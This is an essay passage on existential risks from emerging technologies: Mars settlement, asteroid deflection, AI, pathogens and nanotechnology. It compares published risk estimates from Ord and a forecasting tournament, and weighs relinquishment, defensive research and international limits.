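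Suppose there is a 2% chance over the next hundred years of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth but can't reach Mars. A Martian city that became independent after 80 years would protect against it for only the last 20, reducing the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. If rivalry between the planets added 0.4 points to the chance of a war that destroyed both, the benefit would vanish. Nobody can estimate either effect well. Shelters on Earth would be far cheaper, and even after a large asteroid impact, Earth would have breathable air and plenty of water. Deudney's fear and the protection against extinction both apply mainly to settlements strong enough to fight, which are a long way off.

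In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Changing an asteroid's speed by about 2 centimetres a second ten years before impact is enough to move it by the radius of the Earth. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid about 160 metres wide and changed its speed by nearly 3 millimetres a second.

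The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so for every asteroid that hits Earth, roughly 3,600 of the same size (60²) pass within the Moon's distance. An attacker would have many more asteroids to choose from than a defender would need to deflect, but making one that would pass at the Moon's distance hit Earth would take up to 60 times as large a push as deflecting one already on course to hit. The attack would also take years, and astronomers around the world could watch it. A government could destroy an enemy much faster with missiles, so only somebody willing to kill nearly everyone would have much use for an asteroid.

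### Comparing the dangers

| Technology | Self-copying | Who could cause a catastrophe | Warning time | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | yes, as software | a few companies and states; more if models leak | unknown, perhaps very short | probably not after loss of control |
| Interfaces | no | governments and large companies | years | yes, unless a dictatorship lasts |
| Genetic engineering | yes, for pathogens | states; perhaps small skilled groups | days to weeks | outbreaks end; mirror bacteria might not |
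| Nanotechnology | only if someone designs it | the first owners of a nanofactory | hours to months | probably not for free-living replicators |
| Energy | no | large economies together | decades | mostly |
| Space | no, unless factories copy themselves | a few states and companies | years for an asteroid; less for a war | no, after a large impact or war |

Joy was right about pathogens and partly right about AI, but probably wrong to treat grey goo as a likely laboratory accident. AI and pathogens also stand out because people are already developing the relevant abilities.

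Published estimates rank the dangers in a similar order but differ widely on their size. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his figures in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters spent months estimating the risks and trying to persuade one another.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Median expert: extinction by 2100 | Median superforecaster: extinction by 2100 |
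|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| All causes | about 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord put nanotechnology in a group of other human-made risks with a combined chance of 2%. His figures cover more than extinction, because he also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or an everlasting dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. That difference can't explain why the experts thought extinction from engineered pathogens was a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind.

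Later events give some reason to distrust the lowest figures for AI. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030, but it reached that standard in 2025. People who underestimate how fast AI is improving may also underestimate its dangers, though faster progress doesn't prove that AI will be hard to control. Ord revisited his book in 2024 and gave no new numbers, but he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He thought the news on AI and pandemics was mixed.

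### Giving up research, building defences or agreeing on limits

Joy proposed relinquishment, which means giving up research that is too dangerous. His model was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be hard, because companies do the work for profit and the same research has good uses. Inspectors would need access to private laboratories and computer networks, and scientists would have to report colleagues who broke the rules.

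Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that a ban on molecular nanotechnology would fail and would mainly stop responsible groups from developing defences. The Soviet weapons programme supports the first of these claims, since it grew after the treaty meant to end such work. In *The Invisible Future*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid answered Joy that he had paid too little attention to how societies shape and restrain new inventions. The response to mirror bacteria is a good example of such restraint. Relinquishment is most plausible there because the banned work is narrow and few people would lose anything, whereas many patients would die if all genetic engineering were banned.

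Another approach is to develop defences before the weapons. For pandemics, this means faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and routine testing of sewage for new diseases. For AI, it includes software that resists hacking and better ways to detect misalignment. Freitas listed three advantages defenders would have over self-copying machines. They could prepare in advance, they would not need to spend effort copying themselves, and destroying a complex machine is easier than building one. He conceded that once the machines had multiplied and begun to attack, preparation would be the only one of the three that still helped fully.

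Joy objected that the defences could be as dangerous as the threat. A shield of nanomachines around the living world might malfunction and attack the life it was meant to protect, much as an immune system can attack its own body. Defensive research can also help attackers. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software helps both the programmers who fix them and the thieves who exploit them. Vaccines and air filters are much less open to this objection, so they are good places to start. Nobody has proposed a defence that would clearly work against mirror bacteria in forests and oceans.

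International limits on weapons have a mixed record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now, partly because of treaties and inspections. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and Ord noted in 2020 that its support unit had four employees. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants, but a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes biological weapons. Treaties between governments also don't directly restrain terrorist groups.

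Rules for AI are hard to time. Amodei argues for limited rules now and stronger ones if clearer evidence of danger appears, because bad regulation can backfire and destroy economic value. The concern is reasonable, though he has an interest in this view because his company would bear some of the cost of stricter rules. But waiting is risky, because the clearest evidence might come only when people lose control of an AI. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips from very few factories, so governments could count those chips and inspect how companies use them. This would stop working if developers learned to train equally dangerous models on a few ordinary computers.
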